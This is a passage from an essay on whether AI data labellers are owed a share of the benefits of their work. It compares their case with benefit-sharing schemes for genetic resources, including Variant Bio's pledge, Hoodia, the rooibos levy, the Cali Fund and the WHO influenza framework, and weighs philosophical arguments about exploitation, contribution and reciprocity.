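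The pharmacy example could help a chatbot user if a developer used their conversations in breach of their privacy rights, even if the developer had bought the conversations from someone else. It would be less help to a worker paid for labels under a valid contract. Proving the source of the developer's gain would also be harder than it was for the estate. The court distinguished HeLa cells, which all come from one woman, from the tyres in an older case, where a buyer sued the makers of chemicals used to produce them. It would have been nearly impossible to tell how much of that buyer's money, if any, had reached the chemical companies. A preference label is more like the tyre buyer's money than the cells if it helped train a reward model that then scored millions of answers for another model.

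The settlements also came more than 70 years after the surgery, and they resolved claims of wrongdoing. That makes them closer to compensation than to the arrangement PXE International negotiated, which gave patients influence over the research while it was under way.

### Variant Bio's 4 per cent

Variant Bio, a Seattle company that looks for drug targets in the DNA of populations around the world, has promised in advance to give away fixed percentages of its study budgets and revenue. Under its *Benefit-Sharing Pledge* (2024), for each project the company gives 10 per cent of the study budget, up to $100,000, to organisations that serve the community. Each year it also gives 4 per cent of the previous year's net revenue. If Variant is acquired or goes public, it will make a final payment based on 4 per cent of its shares, and the annual payments will end.

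Medical Brief compares the 4 per cent rate with the royalties that universities receive for their patents. The geneticist Krystal Tsosie says she knows of no other company with benefit sharing in its mission (*Drug Company to Share Revenues With Indigenous People Who Donated Their Genes*, a New York Times report reposted by WebJosh). Many Indigenous people distrust genetic research after disputes such as the Havasupai Tribe's lawsuit over its blood samples.

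The long-term payments began with a deal with the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, which Variant announced in January 2025. ASCP's *Variant Bio To Share Revenues With Indigenous Communities That Offered Genetic Data* (2025) reports that the deal is worth $50 million and that communities in nine countries or territories will receive part of the money. Their 4 per cent share may come to less than $2 million, because the announcement on Owler describes a total of "up to" $50 million that includes research funding, and the pledge covers only net revenue, which excludes that funding. If $10 million of the total counted as revenue, for example, the communities would share $400,000.

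The money goes to non-profit or government organisations, not to the people who gave samples. This is partly fairness in exchange, because only populations that contributed can benefit, but people in those populations who took no part benefit too. Some communities have also gained in other ways. Medical Brief reports that Variant's research in French Polynesia found no raised risk of a fatal reaction to a gout drug, which encouraged wider access to the drug.

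Several conditions limit what communities can expect. A population qualifies for the long-term payments only while Variant can still use at least 80 per cent of that population's samples. If more than a fifth of the participants withdrew, everyone else in the community could lose the money, so neighbours might press one another to stay in. That pressure is hard to reconcile with the principle that people should be free to leave a study. Variant also promises its best efforts to make its medicines affordable to the communities whose data led to them. The promise doesn't cover drugs that a partner develops in its own research programme, so it might not cover a drug from Novo Nordisk.

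Despite these limits, the pledge is much more definite than a general promise to give back. Outsiders can check the percentage, see which income counts and notice if the company changes the terms. The pledge is still voluntary, and Variant decides in good faith how to interpret it.

### How labels differ from samples

If effort earns people a share of the benefits, labellers have a better claim than most tissue donors. Giving a blood sample takes a few minutes and no skill, while labelling can take months and writing a good medical grading rule requires years of training. But companies pay labellers, whereas Lacks, Moore and the Canavan families got nothing for what they supplied. A wage weakens the complaint that a company took something valuable for free, but whether the wage was enough is a harder question.

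Labellers are also easier to replace. HeLa cells survived when other samples died, and geneticists often want a particular family because it carries a rare variant. A vendor that loses someone who ranks everyday answers can usually hire another person the same week. This makes it harder for labellers to bargain as PXE International did, but it doesn't prove that their work is worth little, just as a hospital can replace any one of its nurses but would have to close if they all left.

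DNA comes from the body and reveals facts about a person's relatives, which is one reason geneticists consult whole communities. In *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that brain recordings used to train AI systems have a stronger claim to protection than text or images, because they come from the body and because hospitals and laboratories have traditionally collected them under tight rules. They suggest relying less on ownership and copyright and more on stewardship and collective governance. A ranking of two answers about career advice does not come from the body and reveals almost nothing about the labeller's family.

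The genetic cases fit unpaid suppliers better. A chatbot user who corrects a wrong answer may never learn whether the correction helped train the next model. Unlike Lacks, though, the user has usually had some notice that it might.

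## Benefit sharing under the biodiversity and influenza agreements

Variant Bio set its own percentages and decides how to apply them. For plants, animals and microbes, governments have tried to require benefit sharing. They have used separate contracts for each resource, a common fund for genetic data, and a standard contract that companies sign to receive influenza viruses. The influenza scheme has raised a lot of money, but the separate contracts and the fund have raised very little.

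### A permit and a contract for each resource

Until the 1990s, a company could usually collect a plant in one country, patent an extract in another and owe nothing to the place it came from. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which doesn't cover human material, changed this by giving each state authority over the genetic resources in its territory. Anyone who wants to use them needs the state's prior informed consent and must agree terms with it, including a fair share of the benefits. Under the treaty, states should also encourage benefit sharing with indigenous and local communities when someone uses their knowledge. The treaty has 196 parties, not including the United States.

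The Nagoya Protocol, a supplementary treaty adopted in 2010, sets out the procedure. Suppose a German cosmetics firm wants to develop a skin cream from a Namibian plant. The firm applies to the Namibian authorities for a permit. If a community has rights over the plant or supplies knowledge about it, the firm needs that community's consent too. The parties then negotiate a contract that covers any fees and royalties, and what happens if the firm passes the material to someone else. Namibia records the permit in an international register, and the firm must be able to show German officials that it obtained the plant legally.

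The check in Germany is the protocol's main addition. Without it, Namibia would have to pursue the firm through foreign courts, much as a labeller in Nairobi would have to pursue a developer in California. Later users can also find out from the permit what the provider agreed to. Labelling datasets normally come with a licence from the publisher but no record of what the workers agreed to.

Negotiating separately with each provider can weaken the providers' position. Many plants grow in several countries, so a company that dislikes one government's terms can approach a neighbouring government. The states are then bidders in the kind of auction that London and Zollman described in medical research.

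### The San and Hoodia

The San, indigenous peoples of southern Africa who were traditionally hunter-gatherers, chewed the succulent *Hoodia gordonii* on long hunts to hold off hunger and thirst. In the mid-1990s the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a South African state body, patented the compounds it believed produced this effect. It licensed them to the British company Phytopharm, which brought in the drugmaker Pfizer and later Unilever to develop a slimming product. Nobody asked the San for permission, and their representatives learned about the patent in 2001.

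In 2003 the research council signed an agreement with the South African San Council. The research council promised the San 8 per cent of the milestone payments it received as the product passed stages of development, and 6 per cent of its royalties. Both percentages applied to the research council's income, which would have been a small part of the sales. If a slimming product had made $100 million in sales and the research council had received a 3 per cent royalty, the San would have got $180,000.

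Pfizer withdrew in 2003 and Unilever in 2008, after tests raised doubts about whether the extract was safe and effective. No licensed product reached the shops, so the San received no royalties. They received a little over half a million rand in milestone payments, worth less than $100,000 at the time, or under a dollar for each of the roughly 100,000 San in the region.

The San received even this much only because part of their share was due before anyone knew whether the product would sell. A labeller who gave up half her pay for a percentage of future royalties would be taking the same kind of risk, which turned out badly for the San.

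The San also consented late, when the research council already held the patent and had licensed it. They could bargain over money but had little chance of stopping the project. A labeller would be in much the same position if a vendor asked for permission after selling the transcripts.

### The rooibos levy

Rooibos is a herbal tea made from a shrub that is grown commercially only in a small part of South Africa. Unlike Hoodia, it was already a successful business when the San and the Khoi, another indigenous people, claimed a share for their traditional knowledge of the plant. The industry at first disputed that the knowledge was theirs. A study for the South African government found no evidence against the claim, and a 2004 law required commercial users of indigenous plants to have a benefit-sharing agreement.

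After years of negotiation, the two sides signed an agreement in 2019. Tea processors pay a levy of 1.5 per cent of the farm-gate price, which is what they pay farmers for rooibos. The first payment, in 2022, was 12.2 million rand (about $700,000), split equally between a San trust and a Khoi trust. The payment was about twenty times what the San had received for Hoodia.

The levy is easy to check because processors already record their purchases, but it misses most of the value that companies add later. If leaf that cost 40 rand a kilogram sells for 200 rand as packaged tea, the levy is 0.60 rand, or 0.3 per cent of the retail price. A foreign brand that turns the leaf into an expensive face cream pays nothing extra.

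The San and Khoi had advantages that most labellers lack. The product was already selling, the law supported their claim, and buyers could not move production to another continent. A few processors handled most of the crop, so they had few companies to collect from.

### When the resource becomes a file

Both agreements concern plants that somebody has to grow or collect. A laboratory can also read the genetic code of a plant or microbe and put it in an online database, where a company can download it and use it to design a vaccine or a skin cream without handling the organism. Negotiators call this code digital sequence information. Dwyer (2025), in *Revealed*, calls it a loophole because the rules on consent and compensation cover researchers who travel to collect samples, but few rules cover access to the databases.

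Separate contracts would be hard to apply to genetic sequences, because a company may search millions of sequences from scores of countries to develop one product and may not know which sequences mattered. Preference labels raise the same difficulty, since a developer may train a model on labels from many people and may not know which labels mattered.

In 2024, at a conference in Cali, Colombia, the parties to the Convention agreed on a fund that does not require companies to work out which genetic sequences they used or where those sequences came from. The Cali Fund opened in February 2025. The parties asked larger companies in industries that use genetic sequences, such as pharmaceuticals, cosmetics and plant breeding, to pay 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue each year. At least half of the money should go to needs that indigenous peoples and local communities identify for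 themselves.

The two rates produce the same payment when a company's profit is 10 per cent of its revenue. Above that margin, a company pays less under the revenue rate. Dwyer calculates that AstraZeneca, with revenue of £41 billion and a pre-tax profit of £6.6 billion in 2024, might pay £41 million on revenue or £66 million on profit. For GSK, whose margin was closer to 10 per cent, the range is £31 million to £35 million.

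### What the Cali Fund has collected

A 2024 analysis for the Convention estimated that the fund could raise $1 billion to $10 billion a year. By October 2026 it had collected $7,085. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports that the money came from three companies. The British firms Prozomix and TierraViva AI gave $5,000 and $1,000, and E-BIOM of Belgium gave $1,085. Two more companies had pledged a total of $3,571.

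These payments are very small. At 0.1 per cent of revenue, $5,000 is the full contribution for a firm with sales of $5 million. The minimum share for indigenous peoples and local communities worldwide is half of the total, or about $3,540.

The main reason is probably that the final text of the agreement says companies "should" pay. Earlier drafts said that they "shall" or "will", according to Dwyer. The agreement also invites governments to pass their own laws or create incentives, but Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet told the news agency AFP that no country had legislation to encourage contributions, or was even discussing any.

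Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told AFP that, without a law, a company that pays bears the whole cost while its competitors pay nothing. Some people hoped that companies would pay anyway for the sake of their reputation. In 2025 the legal scholar Siva Thambisetty called the first contribution "a prize that's just waiting to be won", although she also saw a collective action problem. British officials invited AstraZeneca and GSK to be among the "frontrunners", but neither committed. The American biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks said in 2025 that it intended to contribute, but it isn't among the three companies that had paid by October 2026.

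### The industry's objections

The drug companies say the problem is the fund's design. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN’s Nature Fund* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) draws on consultation documents to report that their international federation, the IFPMA, called the rates "commercially unrealistic" and said countries had set them without proper analysis. The federation wanted companies to choose how much to give, and a guarantee that a contribution would replace any payment a national law required for the same data.

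The worry about paying twice is reasonable. The fund is supposed to give contributors a certificate, but it is of little use if Brazil or India can still demand a separate payment. National governments could fix this by agreeing to recognise the certificate.

A more basic objection is that the rates apply to a company's whole revenue or profit, so a drugmaker would pay a share of its earnings even from medicines that its chemists designed without genetic data from nature. GSK called a simple payment based on revenue "disproportionate" and suggested that organisations that use the databases pay a subscription instead. A subscription would tie payments more closely to use of the databases. But a flat subscription takes no account of how much a user earns from the data, and if the price rose with the value of the resulting products, someone would again have to trace which products came from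 the data.

Companies also warn that payments would slow the development of medicines. In a 2024 study for the British government, the consultancy ICF expected that a compulsory levy, a flat fee and a subscription would all harm innovation to some degree, but that a levy on profits would harm it least. It estimated that a levy of 1 per cent on the UK profits of large companies that depend on sequence data would raise nearly £64 million a year. A compulsory levy would also remove the disadvantage of paying when competitors do not.

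The industry's arguments support changing the base used to calculate payments, and perhaps lowering the rates, but not letting each company decide how much to give, since companies can already give less than the suggested rate and nearly all have given nothing.

### The Yerevan conference

The parties met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that they approved all the major negotiating texts and that the Cali Fund was still nearly empty. The Convention secretariat's closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), announces nearly $2 billion in new money for biodiversity but does not mention the fund.

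The conference's president had submitted a draft decision on the fund, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*. The final wording may differ, but the draft shows how far negotiators were prepared to go. It keeps the "indicative" rates of 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue. A new working group would prepare recommendations for the next conference, in 2028. Until then, the fund could issue temporary yearly certificates to paying companies. The draft also provides for a study of alternatives, including payments based on particular products and services, which might address the complaint about taxing unrelated medicines.

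Under the draft, the fund could make early payouts before 2028 only if it first reached $150 million. That is about 21,000 times what it had collected. If it did reach that amount, half would go to developing countries and other eligible states under this formula:

| Basis for dividing the money | Share | Amount from $75 million |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among countries | 20% | $15 million |
| More to countries with lower income per person | 10% | $7.5 million |
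| By an index of each country's importance for biodiversity | 70% | $52.5 million |

The split between equal shares and the index affects how much money each region receives. Equal shares favour the Pacific and the Caribbean, which have many small states, while the index favours large, species-rich countries such as Brazil and Indonesia. If 140 countries qualified, moving ten percentage points from the index to the equal shares would give each country about $54,000 more in equal shares, but Brazil would lose far more than that from its index share.

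The other $75 million would go to indigenous peoples and local communities. The same formula would divide nine-tenths of it among developing countries, and the rest would go to communities in developed countries. The money could pass through governments or go directly to institutions that the communities choose.

None of these criteria measures whose sequences companies used, so a country could receive money even if no company had downloaded a sequence from it. In Schroeder's terms, the fund collects from companies on grounds of fairness in exchange, because they profit from the data, but distributes the money mostly according to need and conservation. A fund for labellers could do the same and pay for services such as counselling or training without calculating what each label was worth.

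The fund also does little about consent. Companies pay for data that is already public, and the people who live where a sequence came from can't refuse a use they dislike. The CBD Alliance, a network of campaign groups, objected to this in its *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), published by Forest & Finance. It wanted indigenous peoples and the countries that provide the resources to have a real say in how others generate and use the data. A red-teamer who objects to military uses of her data would have the same complaint about a fund that paid her but didn't let her refuse them.

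### Influenza viruses and the standard contract

Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need new samples. For decades, national laboratories sent samples to a network that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates, and companies used them to make vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia, which then had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending its viruses. Its government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and it expected richer countries to buy up the vaccine supply in a pandemic.

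Four years later, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It covers influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, but not seasonal ones. A national laboratory that finds such a virus sends it to the network, whose laboratories can share it with each other under common terms. A vaccine or drug company that wants the virus must first sign a standard contract with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list of six. For example, it can promise to donate at least 10 per cent of its vaccine output during a pandemic, reserve at least 10 per cent for WHO at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

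Companies that use the network also pay a yearly contribution, whether or not there is a pandemic. Together they owe about $28 million a year, half of what the network cost to run when the framework began. Companies with larger influenza sales pay more. WHO spends most of the money on laboratories, disease surveillance and other preparations, mainly in poorer countries, and keeps some for use in a pandemic.

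Manufacturers have paid most of what they owed, and the total since 2012 is well over $200 million. At $28 million a year, they owe more every three hours than the Cali Fund had collected in twenty months. A company must sign the binding contract to get viruses from the network, although the framework is not a treaty and WHO can't fine a company for ignoring it. Vaccine makers probably also pay partly because they sell largely to governments, which are the members of WHO.

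The vaccine promises are less certain than the money because no pandemic has tested them. A government could forbid a factory on its territory to export doses until its own population had been vaccinated, regardless of the company's contract. The framework also has the same gap as the Nagoya Protocol, because the standard contract covers physical samples but a laboratory can now build a vaccine virus from a published genetic sequence. A company that does so may have less need to sign.

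WHO's members adopted a wider Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Under its planned system for sharing pathogens, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, and donate at least half of that. The agreement left the detailed rules to an annex, which countries must adopt before they can sign. Those rules are meant to cover genetic sequences as well as samples.

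### Who pays, why, and to whom

| Arrangement | Who pays | Why they pay | Who receives | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoodia | A state research council | It signed a contract after the San objected | A San trust | Less than $100,000 in total |
| Rooibos | Tea processors | National law requires an agreement | A San trust and a Khoi trust | About $700,000 in the first payment |
| Cali Fund | Companies that use genetic sequences | They choose to | Eligible states, with at least half for indigenous peoples and local communities | $7,085 by October 2026 |
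| Influenza framework | Makers of influenza vaccines, drugs and tests | They need the network's viruses | WHO, mainly for preparedness in poorer countries | About $28 million due each year |

The Cali Fund has collected the least money, although its potential income is by far the largest. Its high rates and careful formula for dividing the money made no difference, because companies face no consequences for not paying. Rooibos processors, by contrast, are legally required to pay, and influenza companies would lose access to something they need if they didn't.

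The influenza contribution is also easy to calculate because it is based on the network's running costs, so nobody has to decide how much of a vaccine's value came from a particular virus. A similar charge on AI developers could start from the cost of counselling red-teamers or training generalists. But the patients whose swabs contain the viruses get no direct payment. That may be acceptable for someone who gave a swab during treatment, but it would be harder to defend for a worker who spent months labelling data if all the money went to institutions.

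### Labels in the archive and labels still to come

Preference labels, like genetic sequences, can be copied by anyone once they are public, and a developer that already has a copy needs nothing more from the people who made them. A voluntary fund for past labels would therefore probably raise as little as the Cali Fund has, even though a contribution of 0.1 per cent of revenue would be only $10 million a year for a developer with $10 billion in sales. Raising substantial sums from past labels would take a law. Publishers could instead release new datasets under a licence that charges commercial users, but developers might choose free datasets.

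Future labels are more like influenza viruses, because developers keep hiring people to produce new ones. New models fail in new ways and take on new tasks, and rankings of an old model's answers may not help with either. Suppliers can attach conditions to work they have not yet done. A standard contract could require every developer that buys labels to pay a contribution, disclose later uses and provide counselling for anyone who reads graphic material. Developers would accept these terms to get the next batch, so workers would not have to prove what their earlier labels were worth.

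Indonesia had virus strains that nobody else could supply, and vaccine makers had one main network to get them from. Labelling vendors, however, compete for the same clients, so a vendor that introduced such a contract alone would probably lose business to one that didn't. For the contract to work, the largest vendors would have to adopt it together, or governments would have to require developers that sell in their markets to use it.

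Developers could also reduce their need for people, much as a laboratory can build a virus from its genetic sequence without receiving a sample. A standard contract that made human labels more expensive would give them another reason to use AI feedback instead. Generalists who rank everyday answers would be the most likely to lose work, because developers would find it harder to replace a doctor who writes new medical grading rules or a Breton speaker who can tell whether an answer sounds natural.

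## Whether fair wages are enough or a further share is owed

A standard contract could make developers contribute more, but whether they owe more is a separate question. A developer could say that fair pay is all a worker is due. People who want a further share argue that developers exploit labellers, that labellers helped create the product's value, that developers should give back in proportion to what they received, and that past injustice forced many labellers to accept low pay.

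### A worker who gets $5 of a $30 gain

Exploitation can leave the victim worse off, as slavery does, but philosophers have found it more puzzling when both sides gain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a seller demands $1,000 for the water that a hiker stranded in a desert needs to survive. The hiker would rather pay than die, so the sale benefits them both, yet the seller seems to be doing something wrong. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer wrote the most influential account of such cases.

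Imagine a labeller who could earn $10 an hour elsewhere. A developer pays her $15, and her work adds $40 an hour to its income after other costs. Together they are $30 an hour better off than if she had taken the other job. She gets $5 of this gain and the developer gets $25.

She is better off than she would be with no deal, but she may be worse off than she would be with a fair one. Schroeder recommends Robert Mayer's definition of exploitation, which uses the comparison with a fair deal. Under this definition, exploiters gain wrongfully by failing to benefit others as fairness requires. If a fair wage were $20 an hour, the developer would wrongfully gain $5 for each hour she worked.

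The argument from exploitation therefore needs three premises: the developer benefits from her work, fairness entitles her to more than $15, and the developer can keep the difference because she is badly placed to refuse. Some philosophers add that an exploiter must know, or be negligent in not knowing, that the gain wrongs the other person. This requirement wouldn't excuse a developer that never asked what its vendor paid.

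Most of the disagreement is about what wage is fair. Three common benchmarks are an equal split, the worker's needs and a competitive price, and they lead to different wages.

### Equal shares and basic needs

An equal split of the $30 would give the labeller a wage of $25. But if the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9 per cent of the roughly $1 million gain from the sale of the water. By the standard of an equal split, the hiker is exploiting the seller. The same problem arises with a doctor who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere and is paid $150 an hour to write grading rules worth $160 an hour to the developer. She gets $50 of the $60 gain, but few people would say she exploits the developer.

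The mathematician John Nash proposed a more refined version, which picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains in wellbeing. If a dollar is worth the same to both, this is an equal split, because 15 × 15 is larger than 10 × 20 or 5 × 25. But a poor worker may value the first few dollars much more than later ones. If her wellbeing rises with the square root of her gain, x, the product is √x × (30 − x), which is largest when x is 10, so her wage would be $20 instead of $25. Nash's rule may predict how two rational people would bargain, but it is a poor guide to fairness because it gives her less for being poor.

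The philosophers Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder argue that a fair exchange must at least meet the basic needs of the people in it. If the labeller needs $600 a week to live on, $15 an hour is enough if she works 40 hours. If she works 29 paid hours, which was typical in the Alphabet Workers Union's survey, she needs $20.69 an hour. A developer that buys five hours a week from her can't easily tell what it owes, because that depends on her other jobs.

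Judging fair pay by need also gives the wrong answer for people who aren't poor. A developer could pay the doctor half the usual rate without leaving her short of food or rent, but she would still have a complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we may instead use need to judge which cases of exploitation are most urgent. This seems right for labelling, where the same unfair discount harms someone on $250 a month much more than it harms a doctor.

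### The price in a competitive market

Wertheimer's benchmark was the price in an imagined competitive market where neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. Richard's *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* illustrates this with a motorist stuck in a snowstorm. A single greedy rescuer could charge 100 denarii, the most the motorist would pay. If a second rescuer arrives, competition brings the price down to 50, the least either rescuer would accept. The motorist still needs a tow, but at that price nobody is exploiting him.

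The gap between the labeller's $15 an hour and the $40 her work brings the developer doesn't by itself show that $15 is below the competitive price. If the gap lasts, it does suggest that something is stopping other developers from bidding for her, since one could offer $16 and still make $24 an hour, and another could then offer $17. But workers compete too, and if 10,000 people could do the job and developers wanted only 2,000, the wage might fall towards $10. The $40 may also be an average, and the last labeller a developer hires may add far less.

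Kuyumcuoğlu notes in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that Sample finds this standard too conservative. A competitive wage in a very poor country may still be too low to live on. Wertheimer accepted that a competitive price might not be just all things considered, and Richard concludes that market efficiency can't settle whether a wage is exploitative. The benchmark is still useful because economists can look for evidence that employers face too little competition.

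On Amazon's Mechanical Turk they have found a lot of it. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, used data on advertised tasks and five experiments that varied pay at random. Both methods gave a labour supply elasticity of about 0.1, which means that an employer who cut pay by 10 per cent would lose only about 1 per cent of the work. Under perfect competition it would lose nearly all of it. In the textbook model, an employer in this position maximises profit by paying:

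wage = value of an extra hour of work × elasticity / (1 + elasticity)

With a labour supply elasticity of 0.1, an employer could in theory pay 9 per cent of what the work is worth, or $3.64 for an hour worth $40. This figure is not a measurement of what employers actually pay. *Monopsony in online labour markets*, a VoxEU column on the same research, suggests that Amazon may find it profitable to run a platform on which employers capture most of the gains.

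*Monopsony Makes it Big*, a review of the field by Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), traces this kind of power to the difficulty of finding other jobs, differences in what workers want from a job, and a shortage of employers. Labelling has versions of the first two, since project code names make jobs hard to compare, and a worker who can't leave home because of illness or childcare may accept a pay cut that others would refuse.

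Freelancers on another platform got a much larger share of the gain from their work than the 17 per cent that the labeller in the example gets. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, estimate that each hour of work created a joint gain of $4.24, of which workers got $1.97, or 46 per cent. They got this share even though about 16,600 people applied for hourly jobs each month and only 1,100 got one. Buyers saw the applicants as quite different from one another, and on average considered only 18 of them before deciding.

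Most of these data are from 2008 to 2010, although a survey of 113 workers in 2023 found similar profit margins. The freelancers named their own wage, whereas labelling vendors and Mechanical Turk employers usually set the rate. Mechanical Turk is therefore probably the better guide for generalists, and the freelance platform for specialists whose skills differ. Unpaid time reduces workers' gains in both markets. When Stanton and Thomas subtracted the cost of writing applications, the workers' total gain fell from $4.52 million to $2.05 million.

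So many generalists plausibly earn less than a competitive wage. A developer could correct this by paying them more per hour, without giving them a share of later profits.

### Whether hiring can be worse than not hiring

Nobody blames a rival developer that uses only AI feedback, hires no one, and leaves the labeller in her $10-an-hour job. It seems odd, then, to blame the developer that makes her better off by paying her $15.

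According to the non-worseness claim, if a company has a right not to hire someone, then hiring her can't be morally worse than not hiring her, provided that both sides agree, both benefit and nobody else suffers. Wertheimer formulated the claim but rejected it. Other philosophers, notably Matt Zwolinski, have used it to defend sweatshops.

Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, replies that the claim that underpaying someone can't be worse than not hiring her confuses how good an outcome is with whether someone acted rightly. Hiring a labeller at $15 may well have a better result than not hiring her, but the developer could also have hired her at $20, and it can't excuse an unfair wage by pointing to a worse option it was free to choose. Wertheimer made a similar point about marriage. Nobody has to marry a particular person, but a husband who leaves all the housework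 to his wife treats her unfairly, even if she prefers the marriage to being single.

Faraci also separates what the employer should do from what everyone else should do. A wage can be wrong even if outsiders should avoid any step that would make the employer withdraw the job. Stanton and Thomas found evidence of this danger when they simulated a 10 per cent tax on people who buy work through the platform. Both buyers and workers lost because buyers posted fewer jobs, and workers lost even when they received the revenue as a lump sum. A levy on human labels could have the same effect, though an employer with a lot of power over wages may be able to pay more without hiring fewer people.

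The non-worseness claim is weaker still when its conditions don't hold. Labels can help a developer automate other people's jobs, so the deal may hurt people who never agreed to it. And if hiring and not hiring are morally equal, we could conclude that ignoring people in poverty is worse than we thought, rather than that exploiting them is fine.

### The claim from contribution

The argument from contribution is that people who help produce something valuable are entitled to a fair part of its value, that labellers helped produce the model, and that their wages came to less than their fair part. It doesn't require anyone to have taken advantage of the labellers. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (2025) makes the point about wages, describing annotators' pay as "significantly disconnected" from the economic value of their work.

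Karl Marx made the best-known argument of this type, that labour creates all economic value and employers keep the part they don't pay out in wages. Few economists still accept this, because land and raw materials have value too, and an hour of skilled work isn't the same as an hour of unskilled work. The philosopher G. A. Cohen tried to save the argument by saying that workers create the product, even if they don't create its value. That is harder to say of labellers, who supplied one part of a model that many other people built.

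The value that labels add to a product is difficult to separate from the value the underlying model adds. Suppose a product is worth $100 million, but would be worth $20 million without the labels and nothing without the model. If the labelers claimed the $80 million that would be lost without the labels, and the developer claimed the $100 million that would be lost without the model, their claims would total $180 million, more than the product is worth.

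The labellers' individual contributions don't sum to their joint contribution either. Suppose 40 labellers together added $80 million in value, but losing any one of them would have reduced it by $100,000. Their separate contributions would total only $4 million. Economists in the early twentieth century defined exploitation as paying a worker less than the last worker added. By that definition, the developer could pay the labellers $4 million and keep the other $76 million without exploiting them. Some mathematical methods produce shares that sum to the total, but somebody would still have to defend the choice of method.

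A labeller who is easy to replace has little bargaining power, but she may still have a claim to a further share. Developers sometimes argue that any one labeller contributes almost nothing because they could replace her tomorrow. They could also have raised any one shareholder's money from somebody else, and no one thinks the shareholder should therefore get no return. Developers have a better argument, that shareholders bought a right to future profits while labellers sold their work for a fixed price.

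### Authors, users and taxpayers

If contribution creates a claim, other people besides labellers have one too. In *A roadmap toward empowering the labor force behind AI*, Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023) use "data labor" for everything from editing Wikipedia to clicking on search results, and estimate that hundreds of millions of people supply it for free. InstructGPT's contractors ranked responses to prompts written mostly by customers, and taxpayers paid for much of the university research behind the technology.

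In one way, people who wrote web pages have a stronger claim than labellers, because nobody paid them. Many also didn't know that a company was using their work. Users at least got a service in return, often for free. Governments can collect the taxpayers' share through tax.

Suppose a developer with revenue of $10 billion set aside 1 per cent, or $100 million. That would give 50,000 labellers $2,000 each, or 500 million authors and users 20 cents each. Having many claimants doesn't cancel what the developer owes each of them, just as a borrower can't refuse to repay one lender because there are others. But if the money were split among 500 million people, each payment would be too small to matter.

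Labellers should be paid well for their time because they worked deliberately, under instruction and often on unpleasant material. But those reasons don't explain why a labeller who earned fair wages should also get a share of the profits before an author who received nothing.

### Reciprocity and the agreed wage

Reciprocity is about what each side gave up for the other. The political theorist Stuart White argues that people who willingly enjoy the benefits of others' efforts should be willing to contribute proportionately in return. He used this principle to question unconditional basic income, which people could receive without being willing to work. In labelling, the principle would require a developer that benefits from workers' time, discomfort and risk to give back something proportionate.

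Dauda and Dierickx trace this idea to Aristotle, who asked how many shoes a shoemaker should give a builder for a house, and answered that money lets us compare the two. On this view, wages can be a proper return if they cover everything the worker gave. A labeller who worked 400 paid hours at $15 an hour received $6,000. If she also waited 100 hours without pay and slept badly for a month because of the material, the developer has probably not returned enough. It could correct this by paying for the waiting and the distress.

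The most common objection to any further share is that a wage is full payment for the work. A car factory worker is not paid each time someone drives a car they helped build, because the worker and the employer both understood that the wage would be the only payment.

Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, takes this further than most philosophers by arguing that valid consent removes the wrong that unfair terms would normally do to a worker, much as an owner's consent turns theft into borrowing. We let people give their property away for nothing, so it is hard to see why they couldn't validly agree to low pay for their work. Ferguson rejects the reply that fair pay is too important to a worker's interests for her to give up the right to it, because having no job is even worse for her interests than having an underpaid one. If her interests gave her a right to fair pay that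 she couldn't waive, they would also seem to give her a right to the job, which hardly anyone believes she has.

This strong defence of the agreed wage works only where consent is valid. A red-teamer who agreed to make chatbots safer did not agree to an intelligence agency's use of her transcripts, so her wage can't have covered that use. Low bids also drive down other workers' pay, as in the auction that London and Zollman described. This is a reason for a minimum wage that workers cannot waive, even when their consent is valid.

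Since 2019, EU copyright law has required member states to let authors and performers claim further payment if the agreed payment turns out to be disproportionately low compared with what the work later earns. A long demonstration might count as a work of authorship, but clicking to rank two answers almost certainly doesn't.

Some people who supply AI companies are already paid for the use of their work as well as for their time. *AI and Captured Capital* (Ajunwa, 2025) describes a 2024 agreement between the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Replica Studios, a company that makes artificial voices. Actors get a fee for the recording session and a further payment that depends on how many lines a finished project uses. But Replica owes the further payment because it agreed to it, shortly after the union's 118-day strike over its contract with the film studios. Labellers could ask for the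 same terms, but the actors' success doesn't prove that developers already owe labellers a further share.

### The investors' risk

Labellers keep their wages if the product fails, whereas investors can lose all the money they put in. A labeller who received a full wage and a share of the profits would earn more if the product succeeded but lose no pay if it failed.

In the earlier example, if investors need $10 of every $40 to make up for other projects that fail, the joint gain falls to $20, and the worker's $5 is a quarter of it. John Locke made a similar point about grain merchants in 1661. He thought that unless they could charge high prices in some ports, they could not cover their losses in others and would soon stop trading.

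But the objection justifies only a return that matches the risk. If $10 is enough to attract investors, they have no special claim on the other $15 that the developer keeps. Labellers take risks as well. Red-teamers on the Outlier project who earned nothing for a failed attack risked two hours of work on each attempt. A labeller could also accept a lower wage in exchange for a share, but someone who needs all her $15 for rent can't afford to.

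### Redress for past injustice

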